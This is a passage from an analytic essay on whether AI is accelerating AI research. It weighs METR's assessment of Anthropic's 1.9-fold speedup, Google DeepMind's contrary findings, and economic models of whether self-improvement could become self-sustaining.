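Two papers are a very small sample. If agents could write an acceptable paper half the time, they would still fail twice in a row one time in four. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already spent months answering the question in another way. No human researcher attempted either project in six days for comparison. Several of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they released the reviews and most of the records so that others can check their interpretation. The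 similar failures in the agents' logs are better evidence than the two grades.

The study also used models that newer ones have since surpassed. Opus 4.8 had a compute multiplier of 0.84 in TasteVal, compared with 2.30 for Opus 5.5. But 0.84 is close to the level of a human expert, and Opus 4.8 still did very poorly in the study, where it had to decide what would count as a good answer rather than improve a score, as in TasteVal.

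Somewhat newer evidence points the same way. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. Two AI reviewers gave the papers average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. The reviewers mostly thought the papers were good enough for a workshop but not for a main conference. With this design, it is hard to tell why a paper is weak. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which scientists supply the research direction, explains that when an agent chooses its own question, either the idea or the execution could be at fault.

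### Why the two kinds of work may speed up differently

AI has two advantages on work that is easy to check, as Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains. Developers can train models on such work because a computer can mark the answers. A model can also test its own work, find its mistakes and keep trying until the tests pass, so an occasional bad decision does little harm. Both advantages disappear when nobody can quickly tell whether a decision was good.

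Anthropic gave a group of agents an AI safety problem with a clear measure of success, namely how much of a performance gap they could close by using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

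In AI research, it is easy to check a faster version of a program against a slower one known to be correct, or to try different prompts on a benchmark that takes little compute. It is much harder to check whether a change will help a full-scale training run, or whether a new set of practice problems will teach a model anything useful. A Redwood Research author has the impression that AI's judgement is improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to act as an agent. In early 2026, the author also thought AI was at least several years from using expensive resources as efficiently as the best human experts. TasteVal suggests that models reached a version of that milestone within the year, though only for small experiments with a clear score.

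The effect of a widening gap on the pace of research depends on how the two kinds of work combine. Suppose that each accounts for half of progress, and that AI makes easily checked work 4 times faster and open-ended work 1.2 times faster. Research as a whole goes 2.6 times faster if the two contribute independently, and 1.85 times faster if every advance needs equal amounts of both. If AI instead makes easily checked work 40 times faster, those overall speedups rise to about 21 times and 2.3 times, respectively.

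Anthropic's view is closer to the independent case. The company argues that ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI might instead become very good at some kinds of optimisation without speeding up every kind of algorithmic improvement, and that the kinds it doesn't speed up would hold back the rest.

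A few important ideas can account for most of the gains. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gains up to 2023 to two changes. If later progress follows that pattern, AI that quickly optimises existing ideas would use up the improvements they offer sooner. Research could speed up a great deal for a year or two and then slow down until the next big idea, which would bring nearby milestones forward much more than distant ones.

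## Has AI progress sped up, and is AI the cause?

If AI has made research much faster, models should be improving faster than they used to. Test scores can help check this without separate measurements of researcher uplift, compute limits and judgement, because they reflect the combined effect of all three. But they also reflect bigger budgets, new training methods and anything else that changed, so a faster rise in scores doesn't by itself show how much AI contributed. The evidence for AI's contribution is much weaker than the evidence that scores are rising faster.

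### The speedup of 2024

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in four measures of AI capability: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark on which models write machine-learning code. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Because a flexible curve will fit almost any past data, Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later scores. It fitted each curve to the scores up to some date, compared the prediction with the scores from the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

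On the first three measures, two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

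AI's help with research can't explain much of this speedup, which came when AI still wrote very little of Anthropic's code. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the ECI began growing 90% faster in April 2024 and the time horizon 40% faster in October 2024. New training methods are a likelier cause. Around that time, developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and to let models do more computation before they answer. These changes came within a few months of each other, so the data can't separate their effects.

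The data also don't show whether the pace changed once or is still rising. On each individual measure, several curves that keep getting steeper predicted about as well as the two straight lines. The curves fit the same past data but soon give very different forecasts.

An industry-wide trend can steepen even when no company speeds up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic made up more of it. Record benchmark scores can behave the same way. If one company gains 10 points a year, and a rival starts 6 points behind but gains 14 a year, the record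 rises by 10 points a year for eighteen months and by 14 a year after that. Following a single company avoids this problem.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR studied a single company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to a list quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw data that included test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic declined a small number of its requests for data. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though the news site KSL notes that AI companies give it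 access to their models.

METR's main public result is that Anthropic's pace of progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times what it was before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's comparison that the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. A podcast episode by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, reports that METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks, and with some models left out. Almost every version gave a factor of about 2.

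This 1.9 is similar to Epoch AI's 90% only by coincidence. The two figures describe changes eighteen months apart, and the later change adds to any gains Anthropic had already made from reasoning models by October 2025.

Unreleased models affect the result because they rule out the possibility that Mythos was a single step up and the pace was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz points out that one could still argue this from the public models alone. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, which the assessment calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower, at least 1.5 in the system card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model.

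Overall, METR judges that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its range of 1.3 to 3 times is rightly wider than the confidence interval at both ends, because the interval doesn't account for the possibility that the index misses important abilities or that the earlier period was unusual. METR had reason to expect a smaller change, since research usually has diminishing returns and AI progress depends heavily on growing computing power. Members of its team still disagree, but most of those who worked on the project now accept a figure of about 2.

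### A steeper line or a single jump

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the same scores differently, as 80,000 Hours explains. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Once Ord allows for such a jump, progress since October 2025 is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. For example, if the old pace was 10 points a year and the past year brought 19, but 5 of those came from the jump, the underlying pace would now be 14 points a year.

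The distinction matters for a forecast because a jump doesn't repeat every year. Three years of progress at the old pace would take 19 months at 1.9 times that pace, and 26 months at 1.4 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. This doesn't quite answer Ord, because compute can grow at the same average rate and still arrive in large steps, and a big step in the middle of a short period makes a line fitted to that period steeper. But compute probably arrived in steps before October 2025 too. If so, the earlier trend also includes jumps, and removing only the latest one makes recent progress look too slow by comparison.

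Another reply, from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, is that the scores were the main evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish, but were never METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says the evidence it couldn't publish made it take the doubling more seriously.

Anthropic's speedup also looks smaller when compared with rival companies' models instead of Anthropic's own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. If Anthropic was catching up, its slow start makes its later pace look better. For example, a company that gained 10 points a year while its rivals gained 13, and now gains 19, has sped up by a factor of 1.9 but is improving only about 1.5 times as fast as its rivals used to. Part of the speedup would then come from adopting methods that others already had, which can't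 continue once the company has caught up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and was convinced.

### Where the 80% comes from

According to 80,000 Hours, METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the present speedup. If Anthropic now moves at twice its old pace, AI accounts for 80% of that increase, and without AI the company would move at 1.2 times its old pace. AI therefore multiplies the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.67.

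METR reached the figure largely by ruling out other causes, including faster growth in training compute. A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the speedup, but METR doesn't think any of them can explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits, because the pace changed around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Researchers in several parts of the company told METR that AI had sped up their work a lot. One described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks."

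That last remark describes a way to save labour and, if the ideas take little compute to test, to get around the compute limit. So far, most of the gain has come from people working with AI rather than from AI doing research alone. KSL quotes METR's understanding that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported "signs of life".

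The argument from timing is weaker than it looks, because METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the speedup began. If they did, the fact that the pace changed when Claude's coding ability improved is little evidence of AI's contribution. In that case, AI must have become the main cause during 2026, which is plausible given how fast the company's code output grew in those months. But if AI's contribution grew that much, the pace should have kept rising through 2026 unless the other causes faded at about the same time. There are signs that some growth rates have risen further, which METR lists among its reasons for thinking the estimate may be too low, but there are too few new models to show whether the overall trend is still getting steeper.

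Staff opinions do little to narrow the estimate. The 12-fold figure from the Slack polls was an average for people who used the most capable internal model. The Indian Express reports that it was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If uplift really had doubled, research would have become 1.4 times faster over those months, with labour and experiment compute weighted equally and σ at 1. METR calls the polls and interviews consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but hard to interpret. Answers of 4-fold or 20-fold would probably have been consistent with that doubling too, because self-reported productivity is only loosely tied to results.

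We can check the 80% against the estimates of researcher uplift by working backwards from the speedup in capability growth to the uplift it implies. The table assumes that AI causes 80% of any speedup, that other causes also work through research, and that research speed rises with the square root of uplift. The third column assumes that faster research speeds up all capability growth. The fourth assumes that half of the growth before the speedup came from training compute, and that AI doesn't affect that half.

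| Capability speedup | Factor due to AI | Uplift needed if research drives all growth | Uplift needed if research drives half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.4 | 1.30 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 4.6 | 7.7 |

The earlier evidence supported an uplift of about 1.3 to 2.5 for researchers at leading companies in 2026. That fits with METR's low figure of 1.3 and Ord's 1.4, but it doesn't fit well with a doubling, which needs an uplift of at least 2.8.

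Several things could explain the gap. Most of the uplift estimates come from before Anthropic had Models 3 and 4, so uplift may have been higher by October. AI may also save more experiment compute than the square-root rule allows, or help produce training data. Otherwise, either the speedup is smaller than 2 or AI's share of it is smaller than 80%. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is a reason to take the lower part of METR's range seriously.

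METR looked for limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data at Anthropic, and saw no evidence that any of them would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. If a shortage of experiment compute were already holding Anthropic back severely, METR might have found signs of it. But METR isn't confident in its conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, so outsiders can't tell whether chips weren't a constraint because AI made better use of them or because Anthropic could buy enough. Only the first explanation would show that AI labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

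### What outsiders can't check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the conclusions depended on them. The conclusions did depend on redacted information, and some of the redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what they cover. METR included a table of the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

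Access to the full evidence would not settle the question either. METR writes that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it. Another group with the same data might have estimated 1.5 or 2.5.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. This argument is reasonable for technical methods but less persuasive for METR's analysis of bottlenecks. Even a summary of which inputs were scarce would help forecasters a great deal, though a rival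 might learn something from it too.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. That threshold matters because the company has promised stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development once AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to 80,000 Hours, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. The August statement was true, but outsiders could not have known how close the figure was to 2. KSL reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

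Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it has crossed the threshold, citing both its current pace and what it expects from its next models. This agrees with METR's conclusion but doesn't independently confirm it, since both rely largely on the same internal data. Anthropic also has reasons both to make this claim and to avoid it, because fast progress may appeal to investors but crossing the threshold commits the company to expensive precautions.

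METR says its estimate could be wrong in either direction. It may be too high if METR has given too little weight to causes other than AI, to the AECI's focus on tasks with checkable answers, or to the unusually slow growth of Anthropic's scores between 2023 and 2025. It may be too low if automation is still increasing the pace, or if the AECI misses improvements that matter outside benchmarks. For example, METR points out that growth in mathematics test scores hasn't sped up much, yet AI has begun to solve Millennium Prize problems.

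### A different answer from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speedup of its AI research from start to finish. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian-language article, describes the report, which accompanied the model Gemini 4 Argon and drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote over 75% of the company's production code, but agents handled only 11.9% of code changes entirely by themselves in September, up from 7.5% in April. People remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong. Argon solved only about half the tasks in an internal test.

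Google DeepMind's own index of progress, built from 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is 1.3 times as fast, which is also the low end of METR's range for Anthropic. The difference isn't statistically significant, so the data are compatible with no speedup, but about six months of scores can't rule out a moderate one. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

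Google's leaders sounded much more enthusiastic. In the same week, the company's co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. Vihan Jain, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AI self-improvement, said the process speeds up when a team starts asking for access to Argon instead of more chips. In an interview at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, credited advances in recursive self-improvement for the company's faster model development and better performance. Mint's summary of the interview, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), reports that he also named Google's infrastructure, custom chips and research spending as advantages.

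Some of this disagreement is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. The Indian Express defines it as an AI system designing its own successor without human involvement. Kavukcuoglu uses the term for AI that assists in developing later models, and by that definition every large AI company has it, whether or not research has become measurably faster. Companies can also release models more often without improving them faster. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 in about seven weeks, but they serve different purposes, such as quick answers or advanced research, so they aren't four successive improvements.

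The interview could also describe a real change, because the October report covered only the period up to Argon and three more models followed. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement, and a chief executive explaining a company's recovery against OpenAI and Anthropic has reasons to emphasise a cause that will keep growing. The report is the better evidence for the period it covers.

### Do the companies differ, or the measures?

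Set next to each other, the two companies look more alike in how much code AI writes than in what they found.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Over 80% (May 2026) | Over 75% |
| Work that AI mostly does itself | 26% of R&D work, with supervision | 11.9% of code changes |
| Index of progress | AECI | 92 internal tests |
| Start of the recent period | October 2025 | April 2026 |
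| Recent pace relative to earlier pace | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) | 1.3, not significant |
| Main explanation given | AI's help with research | For Argon's high score, investment and compute |

The different dates alone could account for much of the gap. If Google DeepMind's pace also doubled in October 2025, its baseline, which covers the period before April 2026, would include six months of faster progress. A two-year baseline would then average 1.25 times the old pace, and the measured speedup would be 1.6 instead of 2. With a one-year baseline, the measured speedup would be 1.33, almost exactly what Google DeepMind found. Nothing shows that this happened, but a comparison that starts in April 2026 is badly suited to detecting a speedup that began six months earlier.

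The same improvement could also look like a burst on one index and a steady rise on the other. METR asked how fast the models were improving, for whatever reason, and then how much of the change was due to AI, while Google DeepMind's main conclusion is about whether AI has sped up the research process as a whole. A company's models could improve faster without such a speedup if it had spent more on training.

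Some evidence suggests that gains in everyday research are smaller than gains on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that records from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than extrapolated benchmarks imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's time-horizon trend would predict. Anthropic hasn't published equally detailed data. If such data showed the same slow growth, Anthropic's 1.9 figure would look more like a result about benchmarks than about research.

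But the companies themselves probably differ too. AI seems to do a larger share of the work mostly by itself at Anthropic (26% of R&D work) than at Google DeepMind (11.9% of code changes), although the two figures measure different things. If AI did that work instantly and helped with nothing else, Google DeepMind's engineers would get 1.14 times as much done, compared with 1.35 times at Anthropic. Anthropic also had more catching up to do with its rivals before October 2025. Both differences would give it a larger measured speedup even if everyone used the same index.

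Comparing the two companies on the same test would take little new research. Google DeepMind could recalculate its index with October 2025 as the dividing date, and both companies could let the same evaluator score their unreleased models on the same benchmarks. Without such a test, a forecaster who applies Anthropic's factor of 1.9 to the whole industry is assuming that the other companies have sped up as much. That assumption matters less for forecasting when the first company will reach a milestone, which depends only on the leader's pace, than for forecasting what AI in general will be able to do.

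## Could the speedup feed on itself?

Even if Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast as they used to, a forecaster has to decide whether that pace will last. AI may have given research a one-time gain when every researcher got a capable coding agent, and research will stay at the new speed because later agents add little. Or the gain may grow with each model, so that research goes twice as fast this year, 2.5 times as fast next year and 3 times as fast the year after, while the company keeps hiring people and buying chips. The most extreme possibility is *self-sustaining acceleration*, which Cunningham and colleagues define as acceleration that needs no growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing power. Even if a company then froze hiring and bought no more chips, each improvement would still arrive sooner than the last.

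We can't yet tell from test scores which of these is happening. *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* reports that some people read Anthropic's doubling as a one-time jump, and a year of scores is too short to prove them wrong. No leading company has stopped buying chips, so nobody has observed how fast progress would be without more of them. The evidence on self-sustaining acceleration comes instead from simple economic models, whose results depend on a few uncertain numbers.

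METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) avoids "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because its meaning varies from writer to writer. Full automation of AI research is especially easy to confuse with self-sustaining acceleration. I. J. Good assumed that full automation would lead to self-sustaining acceleration. But if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than machines' ability to find them, progress slows even with no people involved.

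### When improvements get harder to find

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Chan and colleagues note that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. AI research probably has diminishing returns too.

If AI did all the research, better software would also enlarge the workforce. Doubling the software's efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, or run better ones. Progress would speed up if this workforce grew faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements.

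Each doubling of cumulative research effort produces r doublings of algorithmic efficiency, where r is called the *returns to research effort*. Doubling efficiency takes twice all the research ever done when r is 1, and four times as much when r is 0.5. The table assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, that the workforce doubles whenever efficiency does, and that the first doubling takes six months.

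| r | Research needed for each doubling, relative to the one before | Workforce, relative to the one before | Length of the first four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 6, 12, 24, 48 |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 2 times | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 |

When r is 2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 20 months. That can't happen in reality, and Chan and colleagues point out that computational and physical limits must eventually push r below 1. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that growth can reach infinity on a finite date only if the time for each round of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every round instead took three months but brought twice as many doublings as the one before, progress would still be much faster than exponential, but it would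 be finite on every date.

The speedup can still be large if r is below 1. Suppose efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months, full automation at first makes research five times faster, and r is 0.7. The first doubling then takes less than a month, and each later one takes 35% longer than the one before. The first year brings nearly six doublings, which would have taken 2.2 years at the old pace. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a more detailed calculation in which r is also 0.7 and the first year after full automation brings 3.5 years of progress without any new chips.

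### What would happen after full automation

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The central estimates for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, so progress would speed up after full automation. The 90% intervals are much wider, at roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last excludes values below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, but it used similar data, with the number of human researchers as a proxy for research effort.

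Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate at such values. In their model, the growth rate of software efficiency A is proportional to

A^(λ − β)

where λ measures how much more research labour speeds up progress, and β how quickly further improvements get harder. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and the exponent is 0.39.

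Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues assume that the first takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace, so the second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After eight or nine doublings, which take about 17 months in total, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

The result is sensitive to r. With λ still at 1.40, the tenfold speedup takes 11 months when r is 1.9 and 27 months when r is 1.2. When r is 1.05, it takes seven and a half years and requires fifty doublings of efficiency, which is far more doublings than anyone has reason to think possible. Knowing only that r is above 1 therefore helps a forecaster little.

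The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts from the present pace and leaves out any jump at the moment of full automation, which could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about half a million tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. Dividing the two gives about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This holds only if the AI researchers are as good as human experts and need no more computing power than today's models.

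In another respect, the calculation is generous because it ignores limits on compute and data. Computing power grew quickly during the years covered by the estimates of r, so some of the progress they attribute to researchers probably came from more chips. If labour accounts for only half of that progress, an r of 1.39 falls to about 0.7 and progress slows after automation. For r to stay above 1, labour must account for at least 72%.

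Measurement problems add to the uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill count people who publish papers as research labour, so their estimate of r will be wrong if people in neighbouring fields also contributed and their numbers grew at a different rate. The estimates also measure training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on what it costs to run trained models. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Cheaper hardware accounts for only part of the fall.

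The true value of r may also be higher than the estimates. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better software for using tools. They may also understate the effect of better researchers, since a thousand mediocre researchers may not replace a brilliant one. But economists have checked the economic models behind these estimates mainly against growth of a few percent a year. Nobody knows whether those models still work when the research workforce grows a thousandfold in two years. The estimates give some support for an r above 1 when chips and staff grow together, but much weaker support when only AI labour grows.

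### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues test whether acceleration would already be self-sustaining with AI as it is now. They follow an improvement once round the loop, in which better algorithms produce a more capable model, the model adds to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

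The strength of the loop is the product of the three factors. The first is r again, but for all research inputs together, including experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have the numbers of staff and chips.

The third factor is 6.5, which they take from the relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling efficiency therefore adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 ECI points. With a return of 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research, so those 4.5 points must double research effort to keep the pace steady. The middle factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means about 15% more research effort for each ECI point (nearly 17% over a full point, because the rate compounds continuously). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the switch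 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual response, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown a clear gain from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. For the uplift over that period they use the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff poll, although they think it is probably too high. Since

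4^(1/16) = 1.09

each point added about 9%. The strength of the loop is then about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration needs. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to raise research effort about 12-fold.

### Which of these numbers are guesses?

Cunningham and colleagues regard the 6.5 as the best measured of the three factors, but it rests on the assumption that better algorithms and more training compute are interchangeable, which isn't quite true if some algorithms help mainly at large scale.

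The return of 1 is much less certain. The tripling of efficiency comes from a 2024 study of models' initial training, and Cunningham and colleagues also cite a later estimate of tenfold a year for all of training. If efficiency grows tenfold while research inputs triple, the return is ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7% per point, so the 9% exceeds it. But research inputs may also be growing faster than before, especially the computing power that runs coding agents, and that would lower the return. AI companies don't publish how they divide their research spending, so outsiders can't tell which correction is larger.

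There is almost no evidence for the middle factor. The 9% estimate is based on the assumption that research effort rises as much as staff productivity, but labour is only one input to research. It also combines the uplift staff reported for Mythos Preview with the score of Opus 4.8. An uplift of 1.3 to 2.5, the range supported by the evidence for 2026, would give only 1.7% to 5.9% per point. If labour has half the weight in research, those percentages fall to 0.8% and 2.9%.

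METR's survey of technical workers provides another rough check. Their estimates of the value AI adds rose from 1.3-fold to 2-fold in a year. At 14 ECI points a year, that is an increase of about 3% per point, which implies a loop strength of 0.2. This figure doesn't account for labour being only part of research.

These are all averages over a year or more, and they may understate the effect of the latest models. Suppose AI raises research effort 1.2-fold over the first 12 of the 16 points, and the last four bring the total increase to 2-fold. The average gain is 4.4% per point, but over the last four it is about 14% per point, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues also think newer systems are approaching the threshold.

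A recent value is much harder to measure than an average. If the final uplift in the example were 1.6 instead of 2, the response over the last four points would be 7% instead of 14%. Nobody can yet measure uplift inside an AI company precisely enough to distinguish 1.6 from 2.

### Why the two calculations can disagree

Even if research today would slow down without outside help, it could still accelerate by itself after full automation. The formula is the same in both cases, but better algorithms increase research effort much more when AI does all the research.

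After full automation, AI is the whole workforce, so doubling efficiency doubles the workforce. The second and third factors then multiply to 1, and the condition is that r is above 1. Today, people still choose the projects and supervise most of the work. Doubling efficiency raises research effort by a factor of about 1.5 if each ECI point adds 9%, and by only 1.15 if each adds 3%. Even with r at 1.39, research effort would need to rise by a factor of 1.65 to meet the condition.

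The feedback loop may strengthen abruptly when AI goes from doing most of the research to doing all of it. Under Amdahl's law, AI that does 90% of the work can make researchers at most ten times as productive. That ceiling disappears once AI can also do the last tenth, so the loop's weakness today doesn't show that it will stay weak. But the estimates for full automation don't show that AI will soon be able to do the last tenth, which may include much of the judgement that models are worst at.

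The loop could also become strong enough to sustain itself for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. It would end once the parts of model development that AI doesn't speed up held back the rest, or once the improvements reached a natural ceiling. Low-level code that uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as efficient.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

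The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), expects AI to keep improving very quickly and to do some research autonomously, but not to set off a runaway process. His estimate, which he calls tentative, builds on Cunningham and colleagues' model.

A loop five to ten times too weak has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. With the other factors at 1 and 6.5, each ECI point would add 1.5% to 3% to research effort, and the 16 points since early 2025 would have raised it by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6. This is close to the factor of 1.1 to 1.6 that the better evidence suggests, based on an uplift of 1.3 to 2.5 and half the weight on labour. Naam's estimate is therefore more believable as an average since early 2025 than the 0.56 that follows from the staff poll.

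Naam also relies on OpenAI's records of its own agents. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, the longest tasks they completed 80% of the time took people about 15 minutes. Naam calculates that benchmark trends implied about four hours for a model of that period, 16 times as long. He acknowledges that the tasks differ, but agents that often need help with tasks longer than 15 minutes can't yet run a project that takes months.

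He then compares OpenAI's use of AI with the number of experiments its researchers ran. AI use per researcher, measured in tokens, grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If that pattern held, output would rise with roughly the tenth root of AI use, so doubling output would take about a thousand times as much AI. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the number of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run, and an agent that helps design a better experiment adds to progress without adding to the count.

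Naam extends the argument to large groups of agents in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* Around 10,000 agents worked simultaneously on OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but that number doesn't show how much the last 9,000 contributed. In the experiments he reviews, adding agents mostly helps solve more problems and does much less to help solve harder ones. *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts more repetition and waste as companies add agents and compute.

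For this reason Naam objects to an assumption in Chan and colleagues' calculation. Their λ of 1.40 means that doubling research labour makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe if researchers duplicate any of each other's work. The objection is a good one, but its effect depends on whether r or β is held fixed. If r stays at 1.39, lowering λ to 1 lengthens the wait for a tenfold speedup from 17 months to 23, and lowering it to 0.5 lengthens the wait to 44. If β stays at 1.01, any λ below 1.01 brings r below 1, and progress doesn't accelerate. Past growth rates are better evidence for r, the ratio of λ to β, than for either number alone, which favours holding r fixed and so the smaller effect. However, they are weak evidence about what would happen with a million agents.

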